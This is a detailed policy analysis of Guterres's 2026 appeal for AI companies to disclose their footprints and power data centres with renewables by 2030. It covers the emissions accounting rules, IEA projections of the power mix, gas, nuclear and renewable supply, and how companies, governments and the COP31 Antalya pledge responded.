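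Amazon's new target covers the carbon intensity of its electricity, meaning emissions per kWh. The company could meet it while total emissions rose, as long as electricity use grew faster than intensity fell. Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose 34% in 2025, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays ‘stubborn’ on net-zero pledge*. Amazon counts nuclear power in its carbon-free portfolio and says it prioritises projects in regions where they avoid the most emissions, regardless of where its data centres are.

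These annual claims are totals for a whole company, so they don't show that "every data centre" runs on renewable power. Google reached 100% in 2025 even though renewable power covered only about a sixth of its use in Asia Pacific. Read literally, Guterres's wording would rule this out, but he was less strict in the interview.

### The dispute over the accounting rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol) lets companies report zero emissions on the basis of annual matching, but it has been revising its rules since 2022. Under the current rules, certificates need only match consumption "as close as possible" in time. A proposal released for comment in October 2025 would require large organisations to match certificates to consumption every hour, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The clean power would also have to come from a place that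 could plausibly deliver it to where it is used.

The proposal would also change how companies count emissions from electricity that no clean purchase covers. Companies can now use the grid's average emission rate if no one publishes a residual mix, which is the average rate for power that no one has claimed. Under the proposal, they would use the rate for fossil-fuel plants instead. If half of the example's grid is carbon-free and the grid averages 400 grams per kWh, its fossil plants average 800. The 1,400 MWh used at night would then count as 1,120 tonnes, twice the earlier figure.

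Supporters argue that hourly matching makes company accounts more believable. GHG Protocol says fewer companies would report using power they could not have consumed, such as solar power at midnight. Some commenters also said that rules on time and place would direct money to new clean plants where grids need them. Zero Carbon Analytics considers annual matching too inaccurate to encourage companies to cut emissions. The battery example supports this, since only hourly accounting rewards the owner for buying a battery.

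Many opponents argue that a company's purchases don't need any physical connection to its consumption. In their view, the market-based method describes what a company buys, and the location-based figure already covers the grid it uses. They also fear that a stricter rule would lead companies to buy less clean energy, an argument that Amazon, Apple and other companies made in a letter to the GHG Protocol. Opponents also object to the cost of collecting and auditing hourly data.

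The cost of data is a weak objection for the largest data-centre companies, because their electricity use is steady and closely metered, and Google already tracks its clean energy by the hour. The objection is stronger for a retailer with thousands of shops, but the proposal would exempt most organisations and let others use standard estimates of how demand varies through the day. The concern that companies would buy less renewable power deserves more weight. A company that can't afford batteries might give up on a solar contract that would have cut daytime emissions.

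Gavin McCormick, who runs the nonprofit WattTime, told Trellis that there was a third option, "cheap but more impactful". The GHG Protocol is reconsidering consequential reporting, which would count how an investment changes emissions even on a grid the company doesn't use. A solar farm that generates 2,400 MWh a day avoids 1,920 tonnes of emissions if it displaces power at 800 grams per kWh, but half as much at 400 grams, so the first investment is better for the climate. But the result depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the investment, and people near a data centre can't use it to learn about the power plants that supply it.

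The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Trellis reported that only 22% of all respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so the result partly reflects the views of those who would have to pay for the change. Tim Mohin, the GHG Protocol's chief executive, said that more respondents wanted a stricter standard than any other outcome, but that they disagreed on what it should be.

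In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's standards board left hourly matching undecided and asked its working group of experts to develop several market-based approaches that reflect the different views. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported then that a second consultation would follow later in the year and the new standard in 2027. By August, the consultation was not expected until the second quarter of 2027, according to *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026), so publication of the new standard that year looks doubtful.

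Even a strict final rule might have little effect on what companies claim in 2030. The proposal includes a gradual start and a clause that protects existing long-term contracts, which almost all respondents supported. A company that signs a 15-year solar agreement now might still be able to count it under the old rules when Guterres's deadline arrives.

Another standard may lead companies to publish hourly figures sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But its new requirements will make major energy users disclose how closely renewable generation matches their use hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Companies can avoid this requirement by not joining, since the initiative is voluntary. If the owner of the data centre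 in the example took part, it would have to publish the 42% figure but could still advertise 100% renewable power.

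## Where data centres get their electricity

Contracts and certificates determine what a company can claim about its electricity, but not which power plants supply its data centres. Renewables physically supplied about 27% of the electricity that data centres used worldwide in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*. Coal supplied about 30%, gas 26% and nuclear 15%.

St. John quoted these shares on the day of Guterres's speech and added that renewables were expected to meet "just half of that demand" over the next five years. The IEA forecast only that renewables would meet nearly half of the growth in demand to 2030, on top of a supply that was still mostly coal and gas.

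### The mix now and in 2030

The IEA updated its projection in April 2026. The full report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), projects that power plants will generate a little over 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030. That is more than the 945 TWh the data centres are expected to use, presumably because some electricity is lost in power lines. Renewables would supply about 360 TWh, gas 340 TWh and nuclear nearly 120 TWh. Coal would supply roughly 200 TWh, up from about 140 TWh in 2024, even though its share would fall to about 20%.

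Renewables and nuclear together would supply a little under half of data centres' electricity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) forecasts that they will supply 50% of the world's electricity. The two figures are close because most data centres draw from the grid and use the same mix as its other customers.

The mix varies widely by region. In the table, the figures for electricity use come from Spencer and Singh, and the 2024 shares come from the IEA's earlier analysis. The regional forecasts in the last row are from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in November by Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

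| | World | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres' use, 2025 (TWh) | 485 | 224 | 117 | 72 |
| Data centres' use, 2030 (TWh) | 945 | 426 | 277 | 114 |
| Coal, 2024 | 30% | about 15% | nearly 70% | – |
| Gas, 2024 | 26% | over 40% | a few per cent | – |
| Renewables, 2024 | 27% | 24% | nearly 20% | – |
| Nuclear, 2024 | 15% | about 20% | nearly 10% | – |
| Largest source, 2030 | Renewables, over a third | Gas, about 60% | Coal, nearly half | Renewables, about 70% (EU only) |

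The United States and China will account for about three-quarters of data centres' electricity use in 2030. In 2025, the IEA expected gas plants to add about 130 TWh a year for American data centres by 2030, which would have brought gas to just under half of their supply. The newer forecast raises that share to 60%.

China's outlook has improved from the 2025 figures, which implied that coal would still supply well over half of its data centres' electricity in 2030. Most Chinese data centres are in the east, where coal dominates the grid. The government prioritises building new ones in the west, which has more wind and solar power, and some provinces require data centres to be built alongside renewable plants.

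Kitson reports that the IEA now expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 while their electricity use doubles. Emissions per kilowatt-hour would therefore fall by about 15%, far short of what Guterres asked for.

### Why new sites turn to gas

Gas plants can run day and night, as data centres do, and gas is cheap in the United States. Speed matters even more. According to Spencer and Singh, developers can finish a data centre in one to two years, but in crowded areas a grid connection often takes longer because the utility must first expand its network. A company that has bought billions of dollars' worth of chips doesn't want to leave them idle while it waits.

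Some developers therefore install gas turbines beside the data centre. They may plan to run the site on the turbines permanently, or to use them only until the grid connection is ready and then keep them as backup.

On-site gas is harder than it sounds, because data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes without it in a year. A single gas turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time, after breakdowns and maintenance. Suppose a data centre needs 1,000 MW and buys turbines of 100 MW each that are available 95% of the time and fail independently:

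| Turbines installed | Total capacity (MW) | Time without full power in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | about 146 days |
| 13 | 1,300 | about 27 hours |
| 16 | 1,600 | about 3 minutes |

Ten turbines could supply enough power, but all ten would be working at once only 60% of the time. Spencer and Singh similarly estimate that a 1,000 MW data centre needs 1,300 to 1,700 MW or more of on-site capacity. Extra turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so some sites also need diesel generators or stored fuel.

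The spare turbines make the power expensive. Spencer and Singh estimate that on-site gas power in the United States costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. On-site power would cost $190 to $300 in Europe, where gas in 2025 cost about three times the American price they assume. This is a major reason nearly all such projects are in the United States.

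AI's demand for power also changes too quickly for turbines to follow. In one case, the demand from a block of servers used for training rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical turbine derived from a jet engine takes about five minutes to start and reach full output. Sites that run on gas therefore also need batteries to cover the gap.

Even the advantage in speed is shrinking. Customers now wait five years or more for large turbines, because orders in 2025 were the second-highest on record and manufacturers can make only about 50 to 60 GW a year. Data centres are only partly responsible. Nearly 60% of the orders came from outside the United States, and few of those were placed because of data centres. Of the 54 GW that American customers ordered, about 10% was intended to power data centres directly. Another 24 GW was ordered for states where data centres' power use is high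 or growing fast.

Most of the gas power that data centres use in 2030 will probably come through the grid. Spencer and Singh project 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by then, enough to serve 9 to 20 GW of demand after allowing for spare turbines. At the 70% load factor they use in their cost estimates, meeting that demand would take 55 to 123 TWh a year, at most about a third of the 340 TWh they expect data centres to get from gas.

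### Colossus and other gas projects

The best-known data centres with their own gas turbines are SpaceX's Colossus sites around Memphis, Tennessee. Spencer and Singh describe an unnamed Tennessee project that matches the first of these sites. It is the largest project so far to use on-site generation as its main source of power. It started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, and reduced them when a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of backup batteries became available.

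The company installed more turbines after what seemed a successful temporary use of gas. SpaceXAI was still bringing turbines to its data centres as SpaceX prepared to sell shares in 2026, Raimonde and Maxwell reported. In August, some turbines at the Colossus sites lacked clean-air permits. Such permits matter mostly to people nearby, because turbines emit nitrogen oxides that contribute to smog. The Trump administration has defended the data centres in court.

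The carbon emissions are also large for a single company. Spencer and Singh assume that a turbine converts 40% of the energy in gas into electricity. At that efficiency, it emits about 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. If the original 400 MW of turbines had run constantly for a year, they would have emitted about 1.8 million tonnes, ten times the Scope 1 emissions that Microsoft reports for its whole business.

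Developers have announced far more gas capacity than they are building. Spencer and Singh count over 100 GW of planned on-site gas for data centres worldwide, only about 13 GW of it outside the United States. They used satellite images to track 63 of the planned power plants, totalling 50 GW. In February 2026, construction had not started on 75% of that capacity, down from nearly 90% a year earlier. Workers were preparing the ground for another 10%, and buildings were visible for 11%. About 5% was complete or nearly so, the same share as a year before.

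Some of the announced plans look doubtful. Energy Central, a power-industry site, reported in April 2026 that Fermi America's planned 17 GW data centre at Amarillo, Texas, had no tenant, no buildings and no chief executive, shortly after the company raised $746 million by selling shares. The gas projects for OpenAI that senators asked about in March total 13 GW, nearly as much as the low end of the IEA's projection for the whole world in 2030. If that projection is right, at least some projects on this scale will have to shrink or finish late.

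Other gas plants are planned for a particular customer. *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, from e-mc2.gr, reported plans for a large gas plant in Louisiana to power a new Meta data centre.

The Environmental Integrity Project, an American nonprofit, estimates that new gas plants for data centres in the United States could soon emit as much as Australia, which emits roughly 440 million tonnes of CO2e a year. Raimonde and Maxwell do not give the estimate's assumptions, but these must include most of the planned plants being built and running at high output. At 500 grams per kWh, gas plants would have to generate 880 TWh a year to match Australia's emissions, almost as much electricity as all the world's data centres are likely to use in 2030. That would require about 100 GW of capacity running constantly, and on-site projects in the United States total only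 about 90 GW. The estimate may also include plants that supply data centres through the grid, or methane that leaks before the gas reaches the turbines.

The IEA's projection implies much lower emissions. Serving 9 to 20 GW of constant demand with on-site gas would emit about 39 to 88 million tonnes a year, or 9 to 20% of Australia's emissions. The nonprofit's estimate is therefore a useful warning about what developers have proposed but a poor forecast for 2030.

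### Coal

When data centres increase electricity demand, a utility can run an existing coal plant for more hours or postpone its closure without building a new one. The existing plant does not then appear in a list of projects for data centres. The IEA expects data centres' demand to increase coal generation in the near term, partly through heavier use of existing plants.

In April 2025, President Trump signed measures to expand the mining and use of coal in the United States, partly to power data centres, according to The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025). In one order, he told cabinet members to identify regions where coal-powered infrastructure could support AI data centres. American data centres still rely much less on coal than on gas. In China, by contrast, coal plants would generate nearly 90 TWh more for data centres in 2030 than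 in 2024, about as much as the increase from renewables, according to the IEA's 2025 forecast.

In the energy crisis of 2026, the world temporarily lost nearly 20% of its supply of liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Asia and Europe reached their highest levels since the crisis of 2022–2023. Several countries switched some generation from gas to coal, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. New renewable plants helped to limit the damage, which supports Guterres's argument that renewables make energy supplies more secure. The switch to coal shows that expensive gas does not automatically lead to cleaner power, at least in the short run.

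### Clean power in operation and on order

Technology companies also finance a large share of the world's new renewable power. They signed about 40% of corporate power purchase agreements for renewables in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Spencer and Singh put data centre agreements in 2025 at more than 40 TWh of electricity a year, about 40% of it in the United States. In Europe, the volume rose from about 1.5 TWh in 2021 to nearly 15 TWh in 2025.

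Contracted renewable power is expected to equal half of the electricity used by commercial data centres by 2027, up from less than a fifth in 2021. These figures exclude companies' own server rooms, and some of the contracted plants are not running yet.

For power at any hour, the companies have turned to nuclear and geothermal plants. Most of these deals concern plants that do not exist yet, as the examples from Spencer and Singh show:

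| Project | Buyer | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna nuclear plant | Amazon | up to 1,920 MW | Operating before the deal |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1 | Microsoft | about 835 MW | Closed; restart planned for 2027 |
| Nuclear deals with Oklo, TerraPower and Vistra | Meta | more than 6,000 MW | Mostly plans for new reactors |
| Geothermal plants by Ormat | Google | up to 150 MW | Agreement signed in 2026 |
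| Next-generation geothermal by Sage Geosystems | Meta | up to 150 MW | Agreement signed |
| Small modular reactors worldwide | Various | 45,000 MW | Announced; first ones expected around 2030 |

Amazon's deal for power from the Susquehanna nuclear plant could supply nearly 17 TWh a year, but it adds little or no clean power to the grid because the plant was already running. Restarting Three Mile Island would add about 7 TWh a year.

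Small modular reactors are nuclear plants that manufacturers hope to build largely in factories and in greater numbers than today's large ones. The planned capacity of these reactors for data centres rose from 25 to 45 GW in about a year. If all of it ran constantly, it would generate 394 TWh a year. But the IEA describes the agreements for this capacity as conditional, and it expects nuclear power for data centres to grow only from about 75 TWh now to nearly 120 TWh in 2030. Most of the 45 GW would therefore do almost nothing to help meet Guterres's deadline, even if he counted nuclear power.

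Next-generation geothermal plants are also at an early stage. Ordinary geothermal plants need natural underground hot water or steam, while the newer designs aim to draw heat from rock in many more places. Each of the two deals in the table would supply at most about 1.3 TWh a year, roughly what Microsoft's Hollands Kroon site uses.

Batteries are spreading faster. Data centres worldwide had about 5 GW of dedicated on-site storage in 2025, not counting the batteries that bridge short power cuts, and Spencer and Singh expect 20 to 25 GW by 2030. Much of this storage will smooth sudden changes in demand, so not all of it will be available to store solar power for the night. One data-centre operator has agreed to buy from a battery project with four times the energy capacity of the previous largest.

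### How much new renewable power the target would take

World electricity generation rose by more than 850 TWh in 2025, and renewables supplied the vast majority of the increase, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. Data centres are likely to use 945 TWh in 2030. If renewable generation grew by about 800 TWh in 2025, it would take about 14 months at that pace to grow by 945 TWh. Generating 945 TWh a year would take about 540 GW of solar panels with an average output of 20% of capacity, or 310 GW of wind turbines at 35%.

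The amount of power to be added each year depends on how much of it has to be new. The table spreads the increase over the five years from 2026 to 2030. Renewables already generate a little under 160 TWh a year for data centres, judging by the figures in Spencer and Singh.

| What new renewable plants would have to supply | Increase by 2030 (TWh) | Per year (TWh) | Share of world renewable growth at the 2025 pace |
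|---|---|---|---|
| What the IEA expects | just over 200 | about 40 | 5% |
| Growth in data centres' use since 2025 | 460 | 92 | 12% |
| Everything renewables don't already supply | about 790 | 158 | 20% |
| All of data centres' use | 945 | 189 | 24% |

The third row is closest to Guterres's demand. The world can clearly build that much, but other users need new renewable power too. The IEA expects world electricity demand to grow by more than 3.5% a year, or about 1,000 TWh. If data centres took a fifth of the new renewable supply without causing anyone to build more, they would meet the target, but world emissions would hardly change.

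If companies keep signing agreements at the current rate, they will not even meet the target. New agreements for more than 40 TWh each year would add a little over 200 TWh in five years, close to the increase the IEA expects. To meet the target, companies would have to sign about four times as much, and soon, because a wind farm ordered in 2029 is unlikely to be running in 2030.

### Supply at each site and hour

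Sites such as Colossus could still run on gas even if the world produced enough renewable power in total. To replace that gas, renewable power must reach the site, which may require new transmission lines, and be available when the servers need it.

The gap is widest in the United States. Gas would supply 60% of American data centres' electricity in 2030, or 256 TWh, which is more than they used in total in 2025. Companies signed agreements for about 16 TWh there in 2025. To replace the gas with renewable power, they would need more than three times as much every year for five years, even before replacing any coal or nuclear power. In Europe, the remaining 30% would be only 34 TWh if the EU forecast holds for the whole region.

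Spencer and Singh found that wind, solar and batteries together can match up to 80% of a data centre's electricity use hour by hour, at about the same cost as contracts that match its use only over the year. Getting close to 100% costs more because the extra batteries are needed only during long spells of cloudy, windless weather. If every American data centre reached 80%, about 85 TWh a year would still have to come from other sources.

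### Whether the industry could do it by 2030

Getting renewable power in time is a bigger obstacle than paying for it. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a year's supply of 945 TWh would cost about $47 billion, plus the cost of batteries and transmission. Five large technology companies spent over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026. These companies could afford to pay considerably more for renewable power.

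Long waits for turbines also weaken the case for gas. A developer that orders a large turbine today may not receive it until after 2030. For developers without a place in the queue, solar panels and batteries could be quicker, especially where land is available and the site already has a grid connection.

Data centres could also get connected to the grid sooner by being flexible about when they draw power from it. Utilities build their networks for the few hours of highest demand, so a data centre that can switch to batteries or postpone some work in those hours puts less strain on them. *Data centres for grids*, an analysis by the energy think tank Ember, concludes that flexible new data centres could reduce both stress on the grid and the need to invest in it. Training an AI model is easier to pause than running a chatbot that people are waiting on. But a data centre that connects sooner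 to a gas-powered grid will still run on gas unless its developer also moves work to hours with plenty of wind or sun.

The IEA does not expect the industry to come close to the target. In 2025 it modelled four cases for the growth of data centres, from slow to very fast, and in each, fossil fuels still supplied around 40% of their electricity in 2035. In the fastest case, fossil fuels met nearly half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030. The cases differ mainly in how much electricity data centres use, so they do not show what governments and companies could achieve by making renewable power a condition of building. They do suggest that slower growth in AI alone would not meet the target.

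Other obstacles are harder for a company to remove. Wind and solar farms, like data centres, have to wait for grid connections, and the United States has cut its support for renewables, as St. John noted. Most data centres that will be running in 2030 either exist already or are in places developers chose for their land, fibre-optic cables or customers. A company can put a new training site next to a wind farm in Texas, but moving an old one out of northern Virginia would be far more expensive than buying certificates.

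The industry as a whole is very unlikely to meet the literal demand for renewable power at every data centre by 2030, because that would require rebuilding much of the American and Chinese power supply in about four years. Matching data centres' total yearly electricity use with power from new renewable plants is more realistic, though contracts would have to increase fourfold almost immediately. Individual companies could do much better than the average, particularly in Europe or at new sites where they choose the location and power supply together. Counting nuclear power would make the target somewhat easier to reach, but the IEA projects that coal and gas will still supply more than half of data centres' electricity in 2030.

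## How companies, governments and campaigners responded

By early December 2026, more than five months after Guterres spoke, web and news searches had found no company that had publicly endorsed, joined or declined to join the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative.

The companies' silence is only weak evidence of refusal. The UN had not asked the industry for its views beforehand, and Guterres gave companies nothing to sign, so even a company that liked the initiative had no list to join. Companies that disliked it could ignore it without consequence.

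### What companies said

In the news coverage on 23 June, neither Reuters nor Wright (2026) quoted a company or government on the AI passage. Wright's Euronews article, *'No more hidden costs'*, drew on reporting by AP and AFP.

Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, said she wanted "one holistic interoperable standard" in an interview she gave before the UN announced the initiative. Axios quoted her in the same July article as Guterres's appeal, but she was not responding to it. Her statement would make it awkward for Amazon to oppose disclosure, but it doesn't commit the company to the UN's version or address renewable power. Axios also reported that top executives at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta generally say they support transparency.

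OpenAI and Anthropic were already preparing to report their emissions in August under California's disclosure law. Anthropic had also joined Frontier, a carbon-removal coalition, according to Raimonde and Maxwell, but its membership does not reveal how much it emits.

Guterres said in Geneva on 6 July that "a few companies have taken first steps", without naming them. He may have meant Microsoft's new list of electricity and water use by site, or Amazon's first figure for its water withdrawals. Neither could have been a response to his June call, because Amazon published its figure on 10 June, before the call, and Microsoft could hardly have compiled a year of data for 29 locations in the two weeks between the speeches.

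### Campaigners and researchers

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large American environmental group, welcomed the call. In its *U.N. Secretary-General Sounds Alarms on Global Data Center Impacts*, Julie Cerqueira, its chief program officer, called the initiative "a key step" towards giving communities the information they need to protect themselves from individual data centres. She also said that some of the world's most profitable companies should not build new fossil-fuel infrastructure for their data centres and leave everyone else to pay for it.

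Guterres asked companies to disclose the footprints of their systems, which they could do without forecasting the impact of any new site. NRDC read the appeal as a request for the expected impacts of planned projects, which is what people in Botetourt County wanted from Google. If communities need those forecasts, the UN would have to write a request for them into the initiative.

Cerqueira also argued that clean energy is the cheapest and quickest way to meet the new demand. Spencer and Singh's figures support her on cost for most of the hours a data centre runs, but not during long spells of cloudy, windless weather. She is more likely to be right about speed at a site that already has a grid connection than at one still waiting for it.

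Kaveh Madani called the initiative "a gift" to the industry and a chance to be "proactive instead of reactive", according to UN University. He directs the institute whose report inspired the announcement, so he is not an independent judge. He argued that companies could correct wrong perceptions of AI by publishing real measurements, and he blamed those perceptions partly on disinformation campaigns.

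Disclosure can help a company when the public overestimates its footprint. Google's measured figure for a text prompt, for instance, is far below the old estimate that people still quote. But disclosure can also give opponents better evidence, as Google's site figures for water did in Botetourt. A company that expects its figures to look bad will see little benefit in the initiative.

Scrimgeour at the Maxim Institute was the most critical, but his objections to the water comparison do little to weaken the case for publishing real figures.

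### Whether customers will act before regulators

Boris Gamazaychikov of Sustainable AI Group told Axios that he expects pressure from technology companies' clients, such as consumer brands, to bring about more disclosure. "I don't think anything regulatory is going to happen soon," he said. His advisory firm stands to gain if businesses take up the issue themselves.

Customers have a reason to ask cloud companies for emissions data. A clothing brand that uses a cloud company's AI counts some of the resulting emissions in its own Scope 3 emissions, and it can't calculate them well without the cloud company's data. A large client can threaten to take its business elsewhere if the company won't share it.

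But the cloud company can answer such a client privately, as Amazon Web Services already does. Customers also have little reason to ask how much land a distant data centre covers or how much local water it uses. Their pressure is therefore more likely to produce carbon figures for clients than the public record that Guterres wants.

Gamazaychikov's forecast about regulation has been only partly correct. Four months after Axios published it, companies had to file their first emissions reports under a California law, but the law's Scope 3 requirement, which would cover most rented servers, is on hold.

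### The repetition in Geneva

Guterres repeated both demands, almost word for word, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to every country. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) dates the speech to 6 July. The UN video story is datelined 7 July but also places the speech on Monday, the 6th.

In his Geneva speech, Guterres set out four priorities and discussed AI's footprint under the last, transparency. He had said in London that data centres could use enough water for the "basic needs" of everyone in sub-Saharan Africa. The official text of the Geneva speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, leaves out "basic", which makes the comparison wrong, because UNU-INWEH counted only minimum household use.

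The Secretary-General's other proposals in Geneva were more developed. More than 20 governments had already nominated centres for a network to help developing countries build AI skills, and he was about to send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. He also set out three rules for a new pledge on child safety. On environmental footprints, he only invited companies "to go much further". He made no such request of the governments at the meeting, but eleven days later, in Shanghai, he asked governments to act on data centres' power.

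In London, Guterres also announced a September meeting of world leaders on moving away from fossil fuels, Reuters reported. A news search found no report that he repeated the AI demands at the General Assembly.

### What governments did

On the day of the London speech, Canada and the European Union issued a joint statement backing the methane appeal but not the demands on AI.

The EU's reporting rules for data centres and China's renewable-power requirements resemble those demands, but both predate the speech. The United States is unlikely to support a renewables-only target because, as Wright noted in her report on the speech, the Trump administration backs coal, oil and gas.

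Türkiye took up the subject most actively, as host of COP31, the UN's yearly climate conference, in Antalya in November. On 21 September it said it would make "climate-responsible AI" a priority and push technology companies to power data centres with clean energy, according to Muser Press' *COP31 host says AI's climate footprint to be a summit priority* (2026). On 16 November the COP31 presidency and the UN agency ITU launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge.

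COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* covers many of the same topics as Guterres's appeal but is not presented as a continuation of it. Its preamble cites earlier climate decisions, a 2025 UN Environment Assembly resolution on AI, and texts from UNESCO and the ITU, but does not mention Guterres's initiative. The press release about the launch, ITU (2026), does not mention it either. The table compares the release's summary of what signatories agree to do with what Guterres asked for.

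| | Guterres's appeal | Antalya pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Major AI companies | Countries, companies, cities, researchers and others |
| Disclosure | Publish carbon, water and land footprints | Support assessment and reporting of AI's footprint |
| Power | Renewables at every data centre | More low- and zero-emission energy |
| Nuclear power | Does not count | Appears to count |
| Deadline for power | 2030 | None in the summary |
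| Method | None named | ITU guidelines |
| Way to join | None | Online form |
| Follow-up | None announced | Yearly, to 2030 |

The pledge has the practical parts that the initiative lacks, and the most useful is probably the measurement method. The ITU, a UN agency, already had guidelines for measuring AI's environmental footprint in February 2026, four months before Guterres asked companies to publish their figures. If all signatories used these guidelines, their figures would be much easier to compare.

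The promises are much weaker than what Guterres asked for. A company that raised the clean share of its electricity from 27% to 28% would be "increasing the use" of clean power. A signatory could also support reporting without publishing anything about itself, for instance by helping to develop a method. The text says that its objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations", and that signatories will follow national laws on data sharing and disclosure. A government that treats data centres' electricity use as confidential could therefore sign without changing its rules.

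### Who signed in Antalya

The pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments at its launch, according to *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026), a UN News report republished by allAfrica. Endorsers choose their own commitments, so the total does not show how much any of them will do.

Only ten of the pledge's 80 signatories were countries. The United States, China and the European Union were not among them, according to eNCA's *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026), an AFP report. The report did not say whether the United Kingdom had signed. The decisions of the United States and China matter most because the two countries account for most of data centres' electricity use.

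Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign either. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, did. That is the closest an industry association has come to accepting something like Guterres's demands, but the council's signature does not oblige Amazon to publish its electricity use.

Two days after the launch, the Palestinian news agency Safa reported in *عمالقة التكنولوجيا يرفضون تعهداً بيئياً للذكاء الاصطناعي في "كوب 31"* (2026) that large American technology companies had not signed the pledge and that China's Alibaba was the only big technology company that had. The Chinese government had not joined the pledge, and Alibaba may not be one of the companies Guterres had in mind.

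Nvidia joined an earlier voluntary group, the 2025 Coalition for Sustainable AI, along with AMD, IBM and Mistral AI. That coalition had no binding or financial commitment attached, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Data center operators, suppliers and chip designers form coalition for sustainable AI*. Companies may be warier of the Antalya pledge because it includes yearly progress checks, or they may not have decided by launch day. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told AFP that "eighty is not a limit" and that he hoped others would join.

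Campaigners were less pleased with the pledge than NRDC had been with the original appeal. Jill McArdle of the nonprofit Beyond Fossil Fuels called it a "distraction" with vague promises, eNCA reported. She feared it would give big technology companies, most of which have not yet joined, "a green stamp" without making them deal with the real effects of their data centres.

Evan Tachovsky, the chief data and AI officer at the World Resources Institute, was more positive. In the institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), published three weeks before the launch, he said the pledge set the right direction but had no means of holding signatories to it. He also objected that it included no commitment to involve communities in decisions about data centres and no safeguards for water and air quality. He wants governments to require full disclosure, including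 of energy and water use, and to make companies pay for their own grid upgrades.

Tachovsky's proposal addresses the main weakness of both the appeal and the pledge, which is that the companies with the most to disclose can stay out. Governments could act on it through their own laws without waiting for the UN, though few governments with many data centres seem eager to do so.

### After Guterres

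No UN body appears to have taken charge of the initiative, and Guterres's successor can't yet do so because none has been chosen. Guterres's term ends on 31 December. On 4 December the Security Council was still divided over eight candidates, according to *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an AP report published by Arab News.

The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. On 1 December, Enikos' *Η Ρεμπέκα Γκρίνσπαν επικράτησε στη 10η άτυπη ψηφοφορία* (2026) reported that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth informal poll with 11 votes for and four against. Nine votes would be enough if no permanent member objected, but two permanent members had opposed her in October (Massoud, 2026, *Grynspan stays ahead in sixth UN Secretary General vote*).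 The UN Charter does not state what happens if the Council can't agree (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*).

Two of the candidates for secretary-general spoke about AI before the General Assembly in August. Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to harness its opportunities and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador to safeguard human dignity, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026). Neither promise, as Xinhua reported it, concerned AI's use of electricity, water or land.

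A new Secretary-General could let the initiative lapse by not mentioning it, because Guterres proposed it in a speech and did not ask member states to vote on it. Governments could still take it up at meetings that will continue after he leaves office. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. The first check on the Antalya pledge will follow at COP32, and the ITU plans to repeat the check every year until 2030, the deadline Guterres set for renewable power.
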